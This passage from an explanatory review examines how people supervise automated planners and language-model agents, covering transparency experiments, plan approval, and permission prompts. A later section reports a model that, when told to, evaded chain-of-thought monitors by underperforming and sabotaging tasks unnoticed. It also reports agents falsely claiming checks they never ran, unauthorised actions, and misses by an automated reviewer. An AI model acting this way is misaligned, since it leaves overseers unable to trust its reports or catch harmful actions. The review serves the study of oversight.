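| Trust rating | 3.66 | 4.04 | 0.01 |
| Usability rating | 2.13 | 2.23 | 0.25 |

People who could choose what to open also responded about 15 per cent faster (p = 0.04). The paper claims a lower workload too, but the published results contain response times and no direct measure of workload. The gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

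The rise in trust isn't clearly a benefit, since people who got nearly half of their decisions wrong trusted the planner more without becoming reliably better at judging its plans. Still, the experiment suggests that letting people skip information saves time without an obvious loss of accuracy. A larger experiment would be needed to check whether people skip the parts that reveal mistakes.

Operators also have to realise that there is something to ask about. The students who planned their degrees with iPass rarely requested explanations, and someone supervising many vehicles may not notice that a plan has changed. AIM, a system described in another paper in Madumal and colleagues' collection, tries to solve this problem for one person supervising more than a dozen vehicles.

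AIM records which reports and software led to each recommendation. When a new intelligence report affects a vehicle's task, the operator gets a notification that an explanation is available. A virtual presenter can then describe the chain of events and show the places on a map. The software can shorten this account according to the operator's workload and what it estimates they already know. Only the alert has to come immediately, so the design separates it from the full account. The paper describes a working demonstration but doesn't test whether operators make better decisions with it.

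### Letting the operator choose a level

Asking for each explanation takes effort, so an operator might prefer to set how much detail the display shows, which researchers call adaptable transparency. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested it in two more experiments with the vehicle task. Participants used a display with low transparency, one with high transparency, and one that let them choose.

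When people could choose, they selected high transparency on 41 per cent of missions. They chose it more often for missions that seemed difficult, but not for those where more was at stake. Having the choice did not make them use the planner's advice more accurately.

It is sensible for operators to ask for an explanation when a mission looks difficult, but a planner's mistake can make a mission look easy. Suppose a planner overlooks mud on a vehicle's route and recommends that vehicle as clearly better than the others. The choice looks easy, so the operator leaves the extra detail off, even though this may be among the missions where the planner's reasoning most needs checking.

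However, the experiments were not a strong test of letting people choose when to see extra information. The fixed high-transparency display made decisions faster but no more accurate than the low-transparency one did. If the extra information doesn't improve accuracy in a task, choosing when to see it is unlikely to do so either.

Tatasciore and colleagues also combined the results of their experiments with this type of task. Overall, a fixed high-transparency display improved accuracy, reduced decision time and workload, and raised trust, so displays for similar tasks should probably keep the information on the screen by default. This may not suit a display with far more information, where hiding some of it would save more time.

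### Letting the software adjust the level

With adaptive transparency, designers don't have to choose one approach in advance, because the software estimates the operator's state from their behaviour and changes the display accordingly. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built such a system for a simulated search of 15 buildings, half of which were likely to contain gunmen.

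Before each search, a robot inspected the building and recommended light or heavy armour. Searching took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy. Participants who wore light armour and met gunmen lost another 20 seconds to an injury. The robot was right 70 per cent of the time, though participants didn't know this figure.

The low-transparency display showed the robot's finding and its recommendation. The medium-transparency display added a bar showing the danger level from the robot's sensor. The high-transparency display also included seven thermal images from inside the building, so people could look for gunmen themselves.

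The right amount of trust depended on the recommendation. If people followed advice to wear light armour without checking, the search would take on average

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds

Wearing heavy armour took 7 seconds, whatever the robot advised. Ignoring advice to wear it would take an average of 17 seconds, so someone who couldn't check the robot's findings should have worn heavy armour every time.

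The researchers modelled the participant with a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a way of choosing actions when the software can't see the state it wants to influence and has to estimate it from clues. Here the hidden states were trust and workload, each either high or low. Data from 196 people, who had used all three displays, supplied the probabilities. The software then worked as follows:

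1. **Start with an estimate.** The model gave new participants an 87 per cent chance of high trust and a 69 per cent chance of high workload.
2. **Compare the displays.** For each one, the software predicted how trust and workload would change. The prediction depended on what the robot was recommending and whether its last recommendation had been right.
3. **Show the display with the lowest expected cost**, counting both the current building and later ones. Each later building counted 15/16 as much as the one before it.
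4. **Watch the response.** Agreement with the robot was a sign of high trust, and a slow answer was a sign of high workload.
5. **Update the estimate** and repeat for the next building.

For the update, suppose the software puts the chance of high trust at 70 per cent and the person agrees with the robot. In the model, people with high trust agree 97.9 per cent of the time and people with low trust 0.3 per cent. The new estimate is

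(0.70 × 0.979) ÷ (0.70 × 0.979 + 0.30 × 0.003) = 99.9 per cent

The cost of a decision combined two times:

cost = ζ × expected search time + (1 − ζ) × expected response time

where ζ sets how much good decisions matter compared with quick ones. At ζ = 0.5, a second of searching counts as much as a second of thinking. At ζ = 0.95 it counts 19 times as much.

These invented costs show how the choice of display could depend on trust when the robot recommends light armour:

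| Display | Cost if trust is high | Cost if trust is low | Expected cost, 90% chance of high trust | Expected cost, 50% chance | Expected cost, 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 90 | 99.0 | 95.0 | **91.0** |
| Medium | 95 | 91 | 94.6 | **93.0** | 91.4 |
| High | 93 | 97 | **93.4** | 95.0 | 96.6 |

The software would show the thermal images only to someone likely to trust the robot. The real policies with ζ at 0.91 and 0.95 did much the same, using the high-transparency display when the estimated chance of high trust was very high. With ζ at 0.5, the software never used that display, because people took too long to respond.

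EASA's guidance, by contrast, notes that people who trust a system may accept an explanation with fewer details. Even so, an operator who trusts a faulty planner is the one who most needs a reason to check it. A designer who follows EXP-13 should therefore not remove information only because operators trust the planner highly.

### Whether adjusting the display was worthwhile

Akash and colleagues tested the adaptive displays online with two new groups, of 100 and 97 people after exclusions. People made the best decisions when the high-transparency display was always on, but they responded faster with the simpler displays. The adaptive displays fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both decision quality and response speed. People made better but slower decisions with the ζ = 0.91 version than with the fixed medium-transparency display.

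The system therefore lets designers trade accuracy for speed, but it did not beat the best fixed display on either. For a planner whose mistakes could crash a drone, the fixed high-transparency display would have been the better choice in this experiment, provided operators had time to use it.

The way the model represents trust may explain part of this result. A person with high trust almost always agrees and a person with low trust almost never does, so "trust" means nearly the same thing as agreement. The cost formula also assumes that, at either level of trust, a person is as likely to accept a wrong recommendation as a right one. This leaves out the main benefit of the thermal images, which is that people can check whether the robot is right. The software shows the images mainly because they tend to lower trust when it is too high.

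Response time is also ambiguous, because a slow answer may come from someone who is overloaded or someone who is carefully checking seven images. If the software classifies a careful person as overloaded, it may hide the information they were using. Akash and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including the assumption that trust and workload don't affect each other. They also estimated the model from people whose display stayed the same throughout a mission, so it doesn't account for the effect of sudden changes between displays.

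An adaptive display would be safer if some information always stayed on the screen. EASA's guidance allows this, because it describes adaptation within limits the designer sets in advance. For a drone, the route, battery charge and any new aircraft nearby could remain visible while the software adjusts the rest.

The model also needs data on whether the last recommendation was right. Participants found this out within seconds of choosing their armour, but where feedback is slow, the software would have to work without that data.

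## Language-model agents that plan and act for hours

A supervisor who has agreed on a flight plan can follow the aircraft from one-word reports. People supervise language-model agents in a similar way. A language model is software that generates text, and an agent turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a web page, editing a file or running a command. The model then receives the results as text and generates the next action.

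Suppose the flood-response team has two lists of volunteers with 3,000 entries in total. The coordinator asks an agent to merge the lists, remove duplicates, assign each volunteer to a shift and email them the details. The agent writes a four-line plan, the coordinator approves it after two minutes, and the agent works for three hours. The planning horizon is three hours, but the coordinator settles most of what the agent will do in the two minutes before it starts. The coordinator makes other decisions in seconds, such as whether to let the agent send the emails, which nobody can take back.

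Some problems take longer to notice than others, even within the same run. An error message shows at once that a command has failed. But if an agent drawing up a shift schedule treats two people called Ann Hughes as one, the team may not find out until a shift is a person short.

The number of steps makes supervision harder. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, write code and handle files. Events in its runs are typically about five seconds apart, so a three-hour run would produce about 2,160 events. A coordinator who spent five seconds on each would need another three hours.

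### How long the agents run

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code, its agent for programmers. The longest uninterrupted runs lasted more than forty minutes, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) described newer models that users could leave running for hours on large tasks. One customer, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro, has research agents that work overnight and have finished code ready for review by morning. Anthropic chose these examples to promote its product, so they show that such runs happen but not how common they are.

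An agent's running time is easy to confuse with the time a person would need for the same task. An agent might take 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person nearly five hours. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study, points out that this figure measures the task's difficulty, not the model's running time.

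### From the plan to the final summary

Magentic-UI has the elements that are common in interfaces for long tasks:

1. The model writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. If the request is unclear, it asks a question first.
2. The user edits the steps or describes a change in a message. Work starts only when the user accepts the plan.
3. During the work, the model repeatedly generates a short assessment of whether the current step is complete, whether the plan needs to change and what to do next. A changed plan needs the user's approval.
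4. The software asks permission for risky actions. Developers label each type of action in advance, so scrolling never needs permission and uploading a file always does. A click might open a menu or buy a ticket, so another language model judges whether to ask.
5. A log shows the actions as they happen and folds them away when a step is complete.
6. The user receives an answer and any files, and can ask follow-up questions.

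| Element | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | What will the agent do? | How it will do it: "remove duplicates" gives no rule for recognising one |
| User's edits | Is this what I want? | Whether later actions will follow the edit |
| Approval request | May the agent do this now? | Earlier mistakes, such as people missing from the mailing list |
| Running log | What has it done so far? | Which of the 2,160 events matter |
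| Final summary | What is the result? | Whatever the agent didn't check or doesn't report |

The plan is very short compared with the work it covers. On WebVoyager, a test with 643 web tasks, Magentic-UI's median plan had two steps. Its median successful run took 114 seconds, or about 23 events at five seconds each, so each step covered roughly 11 events.

### A plan made of text

The planner that routed drone B used a model of the task in which each action had defined conditions and effects. Software can use such a model to calculate why an alternative would fail. The line "Remove duplicates" in the agent's plan has no defined effects. When the agent reaches that line, the language model processes it with the results so far and generates an action that is likely to fit. The plan influences the action, but nothing guarantees that the action will match the plan.

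The agent's explanations are also generated text. If the coordinator asks why Ann Hughes is missing, the agent might reply that her entry duplicated another one. The reply may be correct, but it doesn't come from comparing the two entries unless the agent runs that comparison.

Ordinary software can still enforce limits on an agent. Magentic-UI can restrict an agent to a list of approved websites, and the agent must ask before visiting any other. This limit applies regardless of the plan. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes an adjustable level of supervision for programming agents, similarly argues that software should enforce the boundary instead of relying only on the model's interpretation of instructions. The coordinator could give the agent copies of the lists and no access to the originals, which would protect the data better than the line "keep the originals" in the plan.

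### Trusting a plausible plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people in planning and execution improves the results and helps people judge when to trust an agent. In a simulation, 248 online participants supervised an agent on six everyday tasks. About half could edit the plan before work began. Independently, about half could check each action and correct or replace it, while the rest had to accept what the agent did.

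Experts had rated the initial plans as correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. One can calculate from the published rates how many of the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans trusted each one. The last column gives the results when nobody intervened.

| Task | Initial plan | People who trusted it | Correct results without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
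| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted 87 per cent of the flawed plans and 87 per cent of the correct ones, so their sensitivity to the difference (d′) was about zero. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear structure made them look trustworthy. One participant wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement.

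The flaws were also sometimes hard to see. The currency task required two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The software turned each step into a single action, so it left out one transaction even though the plan included everything the user had asked for. To see the problem, a participant had to remember from the tutorial that each step produced only one action.

The table also shows that operators need to do more than judge the plan correctly. The agent had a correct plan for the Japan trip but usually chose an itinerary that broke the user's requirements, while its flawed plan for the credit card usually led to the right result. Across all conditions, the agent failed 235 of the 717 tasks that had a top-rated plan, mostly because it filled in a wrong detail or didn't produce a valid action.

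Overall, editing slightly reduced the quality of the plans. It helped a little where the plan needed it, raising the success rate in the currency task from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent. But people also damaged good plans, and in the alarm task their edits lowered the success rate from 95 to 75 per cent when the agent then worked alone.

Checking each action had a more consistent benefit, mainly because it raised success on the Japan trip from about 5 to 23 per cent. Even then, most people let the wrong itinerary through. People involved in both stages had the highest average success rate, 56 per cent, but this wasn't significantly different from the fully automatic agent's 54 per cent. Involvement also increased people's workload and lowered their confidence, without making their trust more accurate.

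The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its success rates are a poor guide to how well today's agents perform. The finding about trust is more likely to last, because newer models write at least as plausibly. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make the remaining ones easier to spot. People in the experiment also couldn't change the plan once work had started, whereas Magentic-UI lets them.

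### Help from a user who never gets tired

To test whether a little human help improves an agent's results, Mozannar and colleagues used a language model to simulate the user. Their agent, Magentic-UI, worked on 162 questions from GAIA, a test that requires web searches and work with files. It answered 30.3 per cent correctly on its own, and 51.9 per cent with help from a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan for each question.

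The agent asked the simulated user for help in only 10 per cent of tasks, but the user also supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of tasks, when the agent hadn't produced one. Part of the gain from involving the user may therefore come from the user doing the task. The test also can't show how well a person would supervise, because the simulated user is a language model and people can get bored with checking.

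In a separate study, 12 people used Magentic-UI for an hour and ran three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and collecting recipes. They often edited plans, usually to add preferences that the agent couldn't have known. Judging by He and colleagues' results, letting people add preferences is a better reason to show a plan than helping them catch errors. Several people found the plans wordy, with more than one idea in a step.

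The users wanted the agent to ask before paying, but half thought it didn't need approval to add an item to a shopping cart. Some wanted the option to change a proposed action as well as approve or refuse it. After being away from a task, one user found it hard to work out what had happened.

Participants' final checks ranged from reading all the code and screenshots to a quick glance. One participant noticed in the log that the agent had taken an aquarium's prices from an unofficial website, but decided to trust the answer anyway.

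### What a user can infer from stated reasoning

Many models generate a chain of thought, text in which they work through a problem before they answer or act. If the coordinator reads "these two people may be different, but I'll merge them to save time" there, they know to check the merge. Finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that the work was done properly.

How much misbehaviour operators can detect by reading a model's reasoning depends on how often the reasoning mentions it, which researchers call monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes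 carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as calling the decrease "substantial". OpenAI stresses that its concern rests largely on tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. It also ran tests without such instructions, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that quotes the same documentation. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid coded reasoning in ordinary text.

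Suppose, for example, that an agent does something the user didn't authorise in two of every 100 runs. If such actions appear in the logged reasoning 80 per cent of the time, a user who finds none there can lower the estimated chance of a problem from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. If they appear only 40 per cent of the time, finding none lowers the estimate only to about 1.2 per cent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra received about 53 per cent fewer flags than its predecessor for more serious misbehaviour in simulated programming work. But OpenAI identified that misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, so part of the drop could reflect reasoning that reveals less. The tests that looked at actions are stronger evidence that Astra behaves better. For example, in workplace tasks designed to provoke mistakes, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell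 from 38 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.8 per cent with Astra.

The final summary can mislead too. The system card describes coding tasks selected to provoke false claims, such as reporting a check the model never ran. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as Astra, the newer model. Astra's summaries therefore seem more honest, but its reasoning is less useful to users trying to catch the false claims it still makes.

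Users can rely more on results they can check themselves. Suppose the agent reports that it removed 386 duplicates and emailed 2,614 people. These add up to 3,000, so no entries disappeared, but the agent may have removed the wrong ones. If 40 of the 386 were not duplicates, a random sample of 20 removed entries would include at least one of them about 89 per cent of the time. Checking 20 entries against the original lists takes perhaps five minutes.

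### Approving every step

Requiring approval for every step lets a careful person stop a bad action that no plan mentioned, as some of He and colleagues' participants did with the Japan itinerary. But evidence from programmers suggests that people rarely stay careful.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests to run individual actions but reject 39 per cent of plans. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if only one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people give them more thought, but not that they reject the right ones.

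Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test through a research company. During a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission request whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these requests, while an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
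| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands. They rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue only partly explains why they missed so many, because they approved most dangerous commands even early in a session.

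The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed files, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also benefits if customers let its agent work longer. Still, real users would have to be several times as vigilant as the testers to match the automated check.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to agree that they approved code they didn't fully understand. The survey can't show whether either causes the other.

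Many people also turn approval requests off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent act without individual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, according to The Greek Courier. They seem to have moved from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something looks wrong. This works only if they are watching and can still undo the action.

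### Approving only the exceptions

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, leaves most decisions to software. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit them within the project without a check. Another language model reviews riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, and blocks those that seem dangerous and that the user hasn't authorised. The agent then looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user.

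The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. In tests, the reviewer did worse when it also saw the agent's messages and the results of its actions. Human supervisors might also judge better if they looked at the action before reading the agent's reason for it, although nobody has tested this with people in this setting.

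The check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, which would be two in a run of 500. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but took something the user had said as permission. For example, if the coordinator writes "tidy up the lists", the reviewer might conclude that deleting the originals is allowed.

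Data from real use give some support for approval by exception. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

OpenAI tested a policy that tells the model to get the user's approval before certain purchases and messages. In the workplace tasks, the policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent, because it was already low.

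Approval by exception is the better default for routine work that people can undo. Reviewing each action makes sense when a mistake would be serious and the reviewer has time to think. Anthropic recommends such review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when needed. When the agent reviews other people's code for him, he switches back to approving each action himself.

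Developers seem to want this combination of freedom and limits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 59 per cent of answers about giving agents more autonomy asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. *Hedwig* reports that developers don't want one level of control for everything and often discover what they prefer only through use. It proposes that agents learn from how people respond. But if people approve nearly everything, an agent could learn to stop asking about actions they never really considered.

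Reducing the number of approval requests won't be enough if people approve dangerous commands even at the start of a session. The remaining requests should show the consequences as well as the action. Instead of "Send emails?", the coordinator could see "Send 2,614 emails? You can't undo this, and 386 entries from the old lists won't get one." The 386 excluded entries would give the coordinator a reason to look for Ann Hughes.
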